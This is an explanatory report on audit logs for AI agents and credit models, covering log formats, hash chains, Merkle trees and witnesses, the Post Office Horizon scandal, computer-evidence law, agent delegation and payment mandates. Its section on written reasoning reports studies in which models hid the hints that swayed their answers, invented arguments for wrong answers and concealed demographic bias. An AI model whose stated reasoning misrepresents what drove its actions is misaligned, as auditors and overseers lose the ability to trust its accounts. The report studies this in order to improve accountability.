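*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that follows a language model from its training data through testing and deployment to later changes and incidents. The log also records human decisions, such as approving deployment or waiving a normal control, and the reasons for them. Each entry shares a small set of fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

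Ojewale and colleagues' main example is BankGPT, an imaginary assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income. The bank can use the log to establish which version of the assistant was running that day, what standing instructions it had, who approved it, and whether anyone had made an exception. But they acknowledge that the log shows the order of events and not what caused them, so the bank would still have to study the conversation and interview staff to learn why the advice was bad.

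Nian and colleagues object that this schema covers the model's lifecycle but not what an agent does while it runs. It has event types for the start of fine-tuning and the end of a deployment, but none for an agent's retries or its requests to other agents. In the shirt case, such a log could show which version of the agent was used and who approved its release, but not the timeout.

A deployer needs both kinds of record. The purchase log might show that the agent was running version 2.1, but that is little help unless another log records what changed in that version and who tested it. If the developer had shortened the agent's waiting time from sixty seconds to ten the week before, that change would probably explain the double payment.

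### Drafts for a common format

Three proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, deal directly with agents. All three are drafts by individual authors, and none is yet a standard. Each lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz start from the problem that information about what happened is split among several parties. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

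They propose that each party record its own part and attach a shared identifier that travels with the request. The airline would log the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. These linked records would connect the charge to the user's task, a connection that was missing in Luitel's example of the unwanted shirt.

The draft has four types of record. Interaction records hold what the user and the agent said to each other, action records hold what the agent did, and delegation records hold the authority that one party passed to another. Authorization transition records hold each change in what the agent may do. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of an agent that can read a user's calendar and, once the user approves, also write to it. An auditor can put these changes in order to reconstruct what the agent had permission to do at any moment.

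This would help with the double payment. The user's approval would create a permission to pay one shop $29 once, and the first successful payment would end it. An auditor could then see that the agent had no permission left when it paid again.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the fields for an audit log. Twelve are mandatory, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and the outcome, but the language model's identifier is optional. A deployer could therefore follow the format exactly and still be unable to show that only tested models had made payments.

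The August 2026 version of Sharif's draft also requires each entry to record whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written after a payment can show that the money moved, but not that anything checked the payment first. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, Sharif would therefore require one entry before the agent moves money and another afterwards. In the shirt case, the entry before the second payment would show whether the agent had looked for an unused approval.

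### Content or fingerprints

Sharif keeps personal data out of the log by banning raw inputs and outputs. The log instead holds a hash, a short code computed from the content. Anyone with a copy of the content can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can read the content from the hash alone.

In the March version of the draft, Sharif gives a complete log of a £500 payment by an agent, in a session that lasted 1.21 seconds. Its six entries cover the start, a check against sanctions lists, the result of that check, the decision to approve, the payment and the close. A reader can find the amount, the model, the version of the payment policy, the result of the sanctions check and the payment's outcome, "success". But the payee appears only inside the hash of the payment's arguments, and no entry holds the payment service's reply, so someone with only this log could not say who received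 the money.

Sharif lets deployers keep the raw data in a separate system, which they must link to the log. The audit then depends on whether that system still has the data when a dispute arises.

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) describe a log format that keeps the content of the conversation, with separate entries for the user's messages, the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results, the agent's reasoning and system events. They compared eleven sets of rules and guidance, including the EU's AI Act and the payment card industry's security standard, and found that all call for automatic logging and that those written specifically for AI also call for a record of inputs and outputs.

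Recording full content puts privacy at risk, since a user's conversations with a shopping agent may reveal their address, health or income. The shared identifier in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design adds to this risk because companies could use it to follow a user from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier or giving each service a different one.

Most disputes about a purchase concern the item, the amount, the payee or the approval, so an auditor should be able to read those fields without help from another system. The deployer could keep the rest of the conversation in a more restricted store and put only its hash in the log. Short entries need little storage. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes a day, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year, although copies of web pages would take up much more.

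### Whether to record reasoning

Many agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and proposals differ on whether a log should include it. An international group of AI developers, academics and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and later set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. The group wants developers to log the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it found affected its decisions. It also wants developers to let users inspect what an agent did for them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep their logs consistent.

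The principle calls for more than Nian and colleagues do, since they include actions such as payments and approvals but not the model's internal states. However, it doesn't list the fields a log needs or set a standard for whether a log is good enough, so two developers could both claim to follow it with very different logs.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. Suppose the shopping agent wrote, "The first payment failed, so I will try again." A developer would have good reason to look at how the agent handles timeouts, but an auditor should not treat the sentence as proof of why the agent paid twice. The payment and approval entries are enough to establish that it paid twice.

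### What a scan of six projects found

Little direct evidence exists on how well current agents meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues report scanning the code of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) for security flaws with Agent Audit, a program made by members of the same team. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them classed as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it. A payment tool with this flaw might accept any amount or account number that the model supplied.

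These measurements are of security and bear only indirectly on auditability. The authors reason that a system that does not check its tools' inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that a project without basic security is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. This is plausible, but an agent could still log every argument of a dangerous tool call, and a secure agent could keep no log.

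The count also needs caution. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and then automatically classed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected the broad permissions that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the false-alarm rate may be lower in other projects. None of the six projects is a shopping or payment agent, and commercial systems may have internal logs that outsiders cannot see.

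A direct test would be to run an agent, independently record everything it does, and compare that record with its log. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions on one working system, but they have evidence that detailed logging need not slow an agent much. Their tool Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the deployer's policies, and records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded which component made each call but not the full chain of requests behind it.

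### How a loan log differs

A credit model like the one that refused the loan applicant does much less than a shopping agent. It receives an application and produces one score. A single entry could hold the applicant's figures, the source and date of each figure, the model version, the score, the cutoff, the result and any change that an employee made. The model makes no tool calls or approval requests, so there are few stages that its log could omit.

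An auditor can also repeat the bank's decision if the bank has kept the old model and the model always gives the same score for the same figures. The auditor enters the applicant's figures again and compares the results. Repeating the shirt purchase would be much less informative because the shops' pages will have changed and the agent may choose differently. The agent's log must therefore preserve more of what the agent saw.

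But the most important choices in the loan case may have come long before the woman applied, when people selected the past loans that the model learned from, set the cutoff, and approved both. An entry for her application would show that she scored 610 against a cutoff of 620, but not why the bank chose 620. To explain the cutoff, the bank needs records of the model's lifecycle like those that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

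One applicant's entry also shows little about whether the bank treats similar people alike. An auditor would have to compare it with thousands of other entries, including those of refused applicants, and with the later repayments of accepted ones. This is feasible because every entry has the same fields. Purchases by shopping agents are harder to compare because each may involve different steps.

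The undecidability proposition also applies to loans. If a bank has a rule against using income figures more than a year old, but its log stores those figures without dates, the log will not show whether the bank followed the rule, however many entries it has.

Some lenders may combine the two kinds of system by having an agent collect documents and pass figures to a credit model. If the agent reads a monthly salary of $4,000 as an annual one, the credit model will score the applicant on the wrong income. An auditor who reruns the model will get the same score and find nothing wrong with it. To discover the mistake, the auditor needs the payslip as the agent received it and the figure the agent passed on.

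## How far an audit log can be believed

A deployer usually writes its own audit log and discloses it only after someone complains. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and, after she complains, shows an auditor a log entry that records an income of $38,000, a score of 610 and low income as the reason. A bank employee may have changed the entry after the complaint. Or the entry may be unaltered, but her income was really $58,000. Or the figures may be correct, but the model marked her down for her neighbourhood. The auditor has to check for each problem separately, because cryptography can expose alteration but does little to reveal false figures or misleading reasons.

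### Chaining the entries together

A log is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevents those changes. Most designs rely on hashes, like those that Sharif's draft stores in place of raw data. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a hash of 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

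In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If e₁ to e₈ are the eight entries for the shirt purchase, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together, the chain is

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), …, h₈ = H(h₇ ‖ e₈)

The fifth entry holds the user's approval of one payment. If the deployer later edits it to show approval of two, h₅ changes. Since h₆ is computed from h₅, it changes too, and so does every later hash up to h₈. An auditor who saved h₈ on the day of the purchase can recompute the chain from the entries and see that the result no longer matches. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch which entry changed without having also saved some of the earlier hashes.

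Without a saved hash, the auditor has nothing to compare the chain against. Anyone can compute a hash, so the deployer can edit the fifth entry, recompute the last four hashes in a fraction of a second and present a chain with no visible fault.

### Signing the log

The bank computes a digital signature from the latest hash and a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hacker who edits the log without the private key therefore cannot pass off the rewritten log as the bank's own.

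The signature also commits the bank to what it has already handed over. If the bank gives an auditor a signed hash on Monday and a log with a different hash for the same entries on Friday, the auditor can show a court two conflicting statements, both signed by the bank.

But the bank can rewrite a log that nobody else has seen, because it can sign the new version with the same key. It can backdate entries too, since the time in an entry is just more data for the bank to sign.

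### One entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check when a log is long. An auditor has to work through every later entry to match an old one against the latest hash. For the first of 1,048,576 entries, that takes about 33.6 megabytes of hashes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a faster design based on a Merkle tree. The bank hashes every entry, then hashes each pair of neighbouring hashes together, which leaves half as many. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The eight shirt entries take three rounds. To prove that the approval entry is in the log, the deployer gives the auditor the entry and three hashes.

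| Step | Hash that the deployer supplies | Hash that the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Entry 5, the approval |
| Round 1 | Entry 6 | Entries 5 and 6 together |
| Round 2 | Entries 7 and 8 | Entries 5 to 8 |
| Round 3 | Entries 1 to 4 | All eight entries, which should equal the root |

If the deployer has altered the approval, the last result will differ from the root that the auditor already holds.

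A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 rounds, so the proof for one entry needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The auditor never sees the other 1,048,575 entries, which matters when they are about other people's loans.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors can make the logger prove that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. If the log had eight entries last week and has sixteen now, the new root is the hash of the old root joined with the hash of entries 9 to 16. The logger supplies the hash of the new entries, and the auditor checks that combining it with the old root gives the new root. Other lengths take a few more hashes. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new entries per second, or about 150 million a day, and more than 8,000 audits per second.

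### Different logs for different people

A dishonest operator can get around these checks by keeping two logs. The provider of the shopping agent could show the user a log with one approval and show a regulator a log with two. It would compute and sign a root for each log, then give both people valid proofs. Each proof passes because each person checks it against the root the provider gave them.

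The user and the regulator can discover the trick only by comparing roots. Independent organisations called witnesses can do this for everyone. A witness receives each new root, checks that it extends the previous one, and adds its signature. The user and the regulator accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If a provider asks a witness to sign a second root for the same number of entries, the witness will refuse, and will hold two roots signed by the provider that prove the deception. Witnesses don't need to read the entries, but they must be independent, because a provider could tell a witness it controls to sign both roots.

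Certificate Transparency is a public system that logs the certificates web browsers use to confirm a site's identity. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that it uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach describe. Anyone can search its logs, so a bank can look for certificates that someone has obtained in its name. Purchase and loan logs are private. A deployer could publish the logs' Merkle roots, but strangers could not search the entries, so the people involved and appointed auditors would have to do most of the checking.

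An alteration can go unnoticed for years, even in a well-designed log, if nobody asks for proofs. A bank that sends its log's root to witnesses once a day also has up to a day to rewrite its latest entries.

### Levels of protection and their cost

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of an agent's log on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | How someone could still alter the log |
|---|---|---|
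| 0 | None | Edit any entry |
| 1 | Append-only: the system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries | Get around the system's own restrictions |
| 2 | Hash-chained: a change to one entry breaks the later links | Recompute the chain, if no outsider has a hash |
| 3 | Signed: a third party can verify entries without relying on the original system | Sign a rewritten log with the same key, if no outsider has the old one |

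The weaknesses in the last column follow from how each method works. The scale does not take outside witnesses into account, so a deployer could reach the top level with a log it can still rewrite in private. Few agent systems reach that level. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

The added delay doesn't explain this. Their tool Aegis chains and signs its records, which puts it at level 3. It delays each tool call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and by at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Signing accounts for only part of that delay, which also includes a trip to a server and a scan for risks. A purchase with 20 tool calls would take roughly a sixth of a second longer. The team was timing its own software, but users would barely notice a delay several times as long.

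### A protected entry can still be false

If a bug writes "user approved payment" when the user did not approve it, the chain, the signature and the witnesses protect that entry as securely as a true one. They also don't reveal missing entries. If an agent pays without writing an entry, the chain remains unbroken, and a Merkle tree cannot prove anything about a payment that was never added to it.

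Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs sending events to the log are honest, and they promise tamper evidence only for events logged before the logger turns dishonest. When a user disputes what a shopping agent did, the agent is the program sending the events, so its honesty is in question. It is better for separate software to write the log. For example, an agent can't leave a call that passes through Aegis out of the log, although Aegis can't record a payment the agent makes by another route.

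An auditor can also compare the log with records kept by someone who has different interests. If a payment service's records show two charges and the agent's log shows only one, that is good evidence that the log is missing an entry. The comparison doesn't help if both records draw on the same faulty source, as when five banks buy their scores from one company. It is also impossible when only one side keeps records, as was more or less the case for the people who ran Britain's local post offices.

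### The Horizon accounts

Subpostmasters run Post Office branches in the UK and are responsible for the money in them. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted.

Some of the shortfalls shown by the Post Office's Horizon system did not exist. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. When the screen did not move on, the subpostmaster kept pressing keys, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

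The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number at more than 700. The higher number probably includes cases that other prosecutors brought. The article also says evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that subpostmasters could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

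The Post Office also denied for years that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. In *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by subpostmasters, the High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Tamper-evident logging in which each branch signed its transactions with a key that Fujitsu did not hold would have let an outsider tell Fujitsu's insertions from the subpostmaster's own entries. It would not have exposed the Dalmellington bug, because the branch's terminal would have signed all four transfers.

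The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, Computer Weekly reports in *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. After the judgment, courts began to overturn convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

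Some people who say they paid for false shortfalls have no documents to show it. In May 2026 the government announced a process for these claims, described in the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*. Claimants still have to show that a shortfall more likely than not occurred, but they may sometimes need less evidence than they would elsewhere. Records are even scarcer for Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office at first had no information about the program, and that campaigners and former users had to piece the details together (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

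### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made it much harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly and that misuse had not made the record inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

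A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of its faults. Solicitors Journal cites Paul Marshall's argument that the change rested on a mistaken belief that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. It also reports that the Post Office argued for the change in the Law Commission's consultation.

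The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a January 2025 press release, accepts that Horizon showed the limits of the presumption. But the ministry attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that a new rule would not stop someone from misleading a court. The old rule would still have made concealment riskier, because the Post Office would have had to bring evidence that Horizon worked, and defence lawyers could have cross-examined whoever gave it.

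The main objection to reform is that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till was working, since almost every prosecution now involves some computer evidence. The ministry asked for views on whether the law should distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. An agent's audit log would presumably be the second kind.

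In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice in 2026 to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February, she proposed bringing back section 69. In March, she proposed a milder rule under which computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This version largely answers the objection about cost, since prosecutors would have to prove reliability only where someone had reasonable grounds to doubt it. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said the presumption clearly needed to be removed. Lord Arbuthnot read out from the minister's own letter that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output.

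Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot understood that the minister would rather change the rules of criminal procedure, and on 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, approved draft amendments to the rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. According to its agenda, the draft concerned hearsay and compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which falls well short of abolishing the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect in October and left the part on hearsay unchanged.

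All of this concerns criminal trials, but Lord Arbuthnot also asked the minister to follow the matter up in the civil courts, where a borrower would sue a bank or a shopper would dispute a charge.

### Whether the written reasons were the real ones

Researchers have tested whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what actually influenced its answer, and often it doesn't.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity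 does not explain the omissions.

The same researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they sometimes made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants whose names suggested their race and sex. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, usually in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that race and sex had played no part.

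Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do a task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took work to decode. The models nearly always wrote out the decoding, because they could not use the hint otherwise. An auditor might therefore learn a lot from an agent's written comparison of twelve delivery quotes, but much less from a credit assessment, where an address can influence a model without any visible calculation.

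Firms have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method still works on any model that an auditor can run, because it compares answers instead of relying on what the model writes about itself.

### Running the decision again

An auditor could test whether the applicant's neighbourhood counted against her by changing only her address and running the model again. This is possible only if the bank saved the full input. For a language model, that includes the standing instructions and any documents it read, as well as the application.

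The bank also has to pin the model, which means recording the exact version that made the decision and keeping access to it. The product name is not enough, because the provider may later put a different model behind the same name. The settings and surrounding software matter too. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the bank may be unable to repeat the decision, so it would need to secure continued access before a dispute arises.

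To repeat a shirt purchase without buying another shirt, the auditor has to feed the agent the pages and replies saved from the first run. If the agent tries to open a page it didn't open the first time, such as another shop's, the auditor has no saved copy to give it.

The same language model may give different answers to the same input, usually because of deliberate randomness. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks among the likely ones by chance. A deployer can turn off the randomness and always take the most probable word, or record the random numbers so that an auditor can reuse them.

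Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The computers that run large models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

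In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to one model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that other requests could not affect their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed processing, from 26 seconds to 42 in one test. A bank could accept that delay for loan decisions more easily than a provider could for every conversation with a shopping agent.

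Without such changes, a replay with a different result does not prove that the log is false. An auditor can learn more from many runs. Say the model refuses the applicant in 70 runs out of 100 with her real address, and in 40 out of 100 with an address across town. Her address clearly affects the decision, whatever the model wrote about her income. But the auditor could not be sure that her address caused the refusal she received, because the model often refused her with the other address too.

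## Tracing an action to the person or firm responsible

Even when an audit log can prove that an agent bought a shirt, the user may not know who has to refund the money. The purchase of Luitel's unwanted shirt involved six parties, and the table shows what each can normally see.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction and the charge | Why the agent placed an order |
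| Agent provider | The conversation, the tool calls and the model version | How the developer trained the model |
| Model developer | The text sent to the model and the model's replies | Who the user is and whether the order went through |
| Merchant | The item, price, account and delivery address | The instruction not to buy |
| Payment network | The card, the amount and the merchant | The item and the instruction |
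| Bank | The account holder, the charge and any security check | The item and the instruction |

The chain of records breaks between the agent provider and the merchant. The merchant, the network and the bank all have records of a normal sale. If the agent provider has deleted the conversation or won't share it, the user may have only a screenshot to dispute those records. The chain breaks again between the agent provider and the model developer, because the provider can see that the model chose to order, but only the developer knows how it trained the model.

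### How far each firm can see

A firm in an algorithmic supply chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the firm's accountability horizon in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. The chain can also change from one run to the next, because one service's output may determine which service the software calls next. The full list of participants may become clear only after the purchase, so a diagram of an agent provider's usual suppliers would not show who took part in that purchase. Even the usual relationships are poorly documented, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

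Contracts also make it harder to establish which firm is responsible. An agent provider depends heavily on its model developer, which has many other customers and can refuse to negotiate its terms. Cobbe and colleagues find that providers of AI services use such terms to keep control of their technology while disclaiming liability for the results of its use. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Stern and Greenwood, examines the terms language model companies offer to firms that build shopping agents. Many of these terms put much of the liability on the agent firm, sometimes without a cap, though others are more balanced.

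*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the way several firms' technologies interact, so that no single firm created it or knew about it. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. On those criteria, the agent provider would bear most of the responsibility for the shirt, because it received the instruction and could have blocked the order. The merchant would bear little, since it had no way to know.

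Someone who has lost $30 arguably shouldn't have to investigate six parties. The law could make one firm refund the user at once and let the firms settle the cost among themselves. The user would get the money back even if the chain of records was broken. The firms would still need linked records to divide the cost fairly, and a firm that always paid for other firms' mistakes would have reason to refuse orders from AI agents.

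### Proving that an agent acts for someone

The simplest way to let an agent shop is to give it the user's password, as the Washington Post columnist did with his grocery accounts. The store then cannot tell the agent from the user.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in to the service that holds the account and approves the access, and the service issues a token, a piece of data that the app can present in place of the password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by adding a token with information about the user's identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends both standards to AI agents. The user delegates authority to a particular agent, which carries a signed, machine-readable token stating the limits of that authority. A shop that checks the token can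 tell which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent is acting for, and whether the order is within the limits.

The agent's identifier also has to be hard to copy. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, recommends that agents prove their identity with a private key. It advises against secrets that both sides hold, because automated systems are more likely to leak them.

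Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. Suppose a user allows one agent to spend $30 by Friday, and that agent has a second agent place the order. Under the OIDC-A proposal, the second agent's limit could not exceed $30, and systems would have to validate the whole chain of permissions. The proposal also recommends time limits and requires a reliable way to withdraw permission. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the human who gave it.

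Nian and colleagues describe a case in which the log omits the links between steps. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the software picked the add-on during the run. B will look responsible to an investigator because it acted last. Nian and colleagues also note that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, so they show what an agent had permission to do but not who caused the result.

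### What a signed mandate contains

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, has since taken over its standardisation. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what a user has authorised an agent to do. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies receive a Payment Mandate covering the money. These companies include the credential provider, which supplies the user's card details.

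AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away. The steps for buying a shirt once its price falls below $30 would be as follows.

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that list the acceptable shirts, shops and amounts, ideally with an early expiry date.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. They include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
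3. When the price falls, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a description of it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. Both contain a hash of the merchant's description, which ties the approval to these goods at this price.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits, and the merchant checks the basket against the user's list. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
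6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly.

This process should block the order for Luitel's unwanted shirt. The user never approved a purchase, so the agent would have no valid mandate to show, and a merchant that follows AP2 must refuse the order. AP2 also addresses agents that pay twice after a timeout. An agent shopping alone may not treat a lack of response as a rejection, and must receive a signed rejection of one open mandate before presenting another.

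The evidence is still in several places. The network and the payment processor can hold the Payment Mandate, but the Checkout Mandate, which identifies the shirt, stays with the merchant and the agent. If there is a dispute, someone has to bring the two together. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to verify the mandates but leaves it to others to retrieve them and resolve the dispute. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, where the chain of authority is weakest.

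### When the instruction was vague

Suppose a user asks an agent for "something to wear to a summer wedding, under $100". AP2's standard limits on goods are lists of merchants and item numbers, which can't specify that a shirt must suit a wedding. The agent therefore has to turn the request into specific items, such as a list of twelve shirts, and the user signs the list. If the agent buys one and it turns out to be see-through, the mandate proves that the user accepted that item number at that price, but not that anything on the screen would have warned them.

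With a mandate, the dispute is therefore about how the agent translated the user's request. To settle it, an auditor would need the conversation and a copy of what the screen displayed. AP2 is meant to prevent such misunderstandings by having the agent repeat back what it expects to buy. A merchant can also ask the user to return and confirm an unclear request, but each confirmation removes some of the convenience of using an agent.

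AP2 allows the agent provider to sign a mandate with its own key in place of the user's. The mandate then shows that the provider vouches for the user's approval. This is useful evidence for a merchant, but in a dispute between the user and the provider, it comes from one of the parties.

Criminals can also make an action harder to trace. In an example from an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, a consumer asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. Their agent may have misread the request, a criminal may have taken control of the agent, or a criminal's agent may have impersonated it, and these cases can be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. A mandate tied to the agent's key helps rule out an impostor that lacks the key, but it helps much less with a hijacked agent that has the key and stays within the user's limits.

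### What Visa and Mastercard require

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for agent payments. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the networks want to slow adoption, make users define accurately what they are delegating, and keep transactions secure. Visa requires companies that let users order through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and retain records of each transaction.

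These duties should make the instruction easier to recover because they fall on the firm at the main break in the chain. But the rules make the agent provider accountable to the network, not to the user. A provider that follows them will probably avoid the network's fines. Its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it, but they would have to prove their case themselves.

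### Who bears the loss in the United States

American law had rules for unauthorised payments long before shopping agents existed. Which one applies depends on how the user paid.

| Law | Payments covered | When the payment binds the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including by debit card | The consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if it then did something the consumer did not intend |
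| Truth in Lending Act | Consumer credit cards | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Business payment orders and wire transfers | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The bank would therefore probably not have to reimburse a user who paid for the shirt by debit card, unless the user had already told it that the agent no longer had permission. Paying by credit card might not help at first, because an agent has apparent authority when someone's conduct leads others to believe that it may act for them. But the Truth in Lending Act also lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. The $30 loss can thus fall on either the user or the merchant depending on the card, regardless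 of who caused the mistake.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. If a company's AI agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier and the bank followed the agreed procedure, the company has to recover the money from the supplier or the agent's provider.

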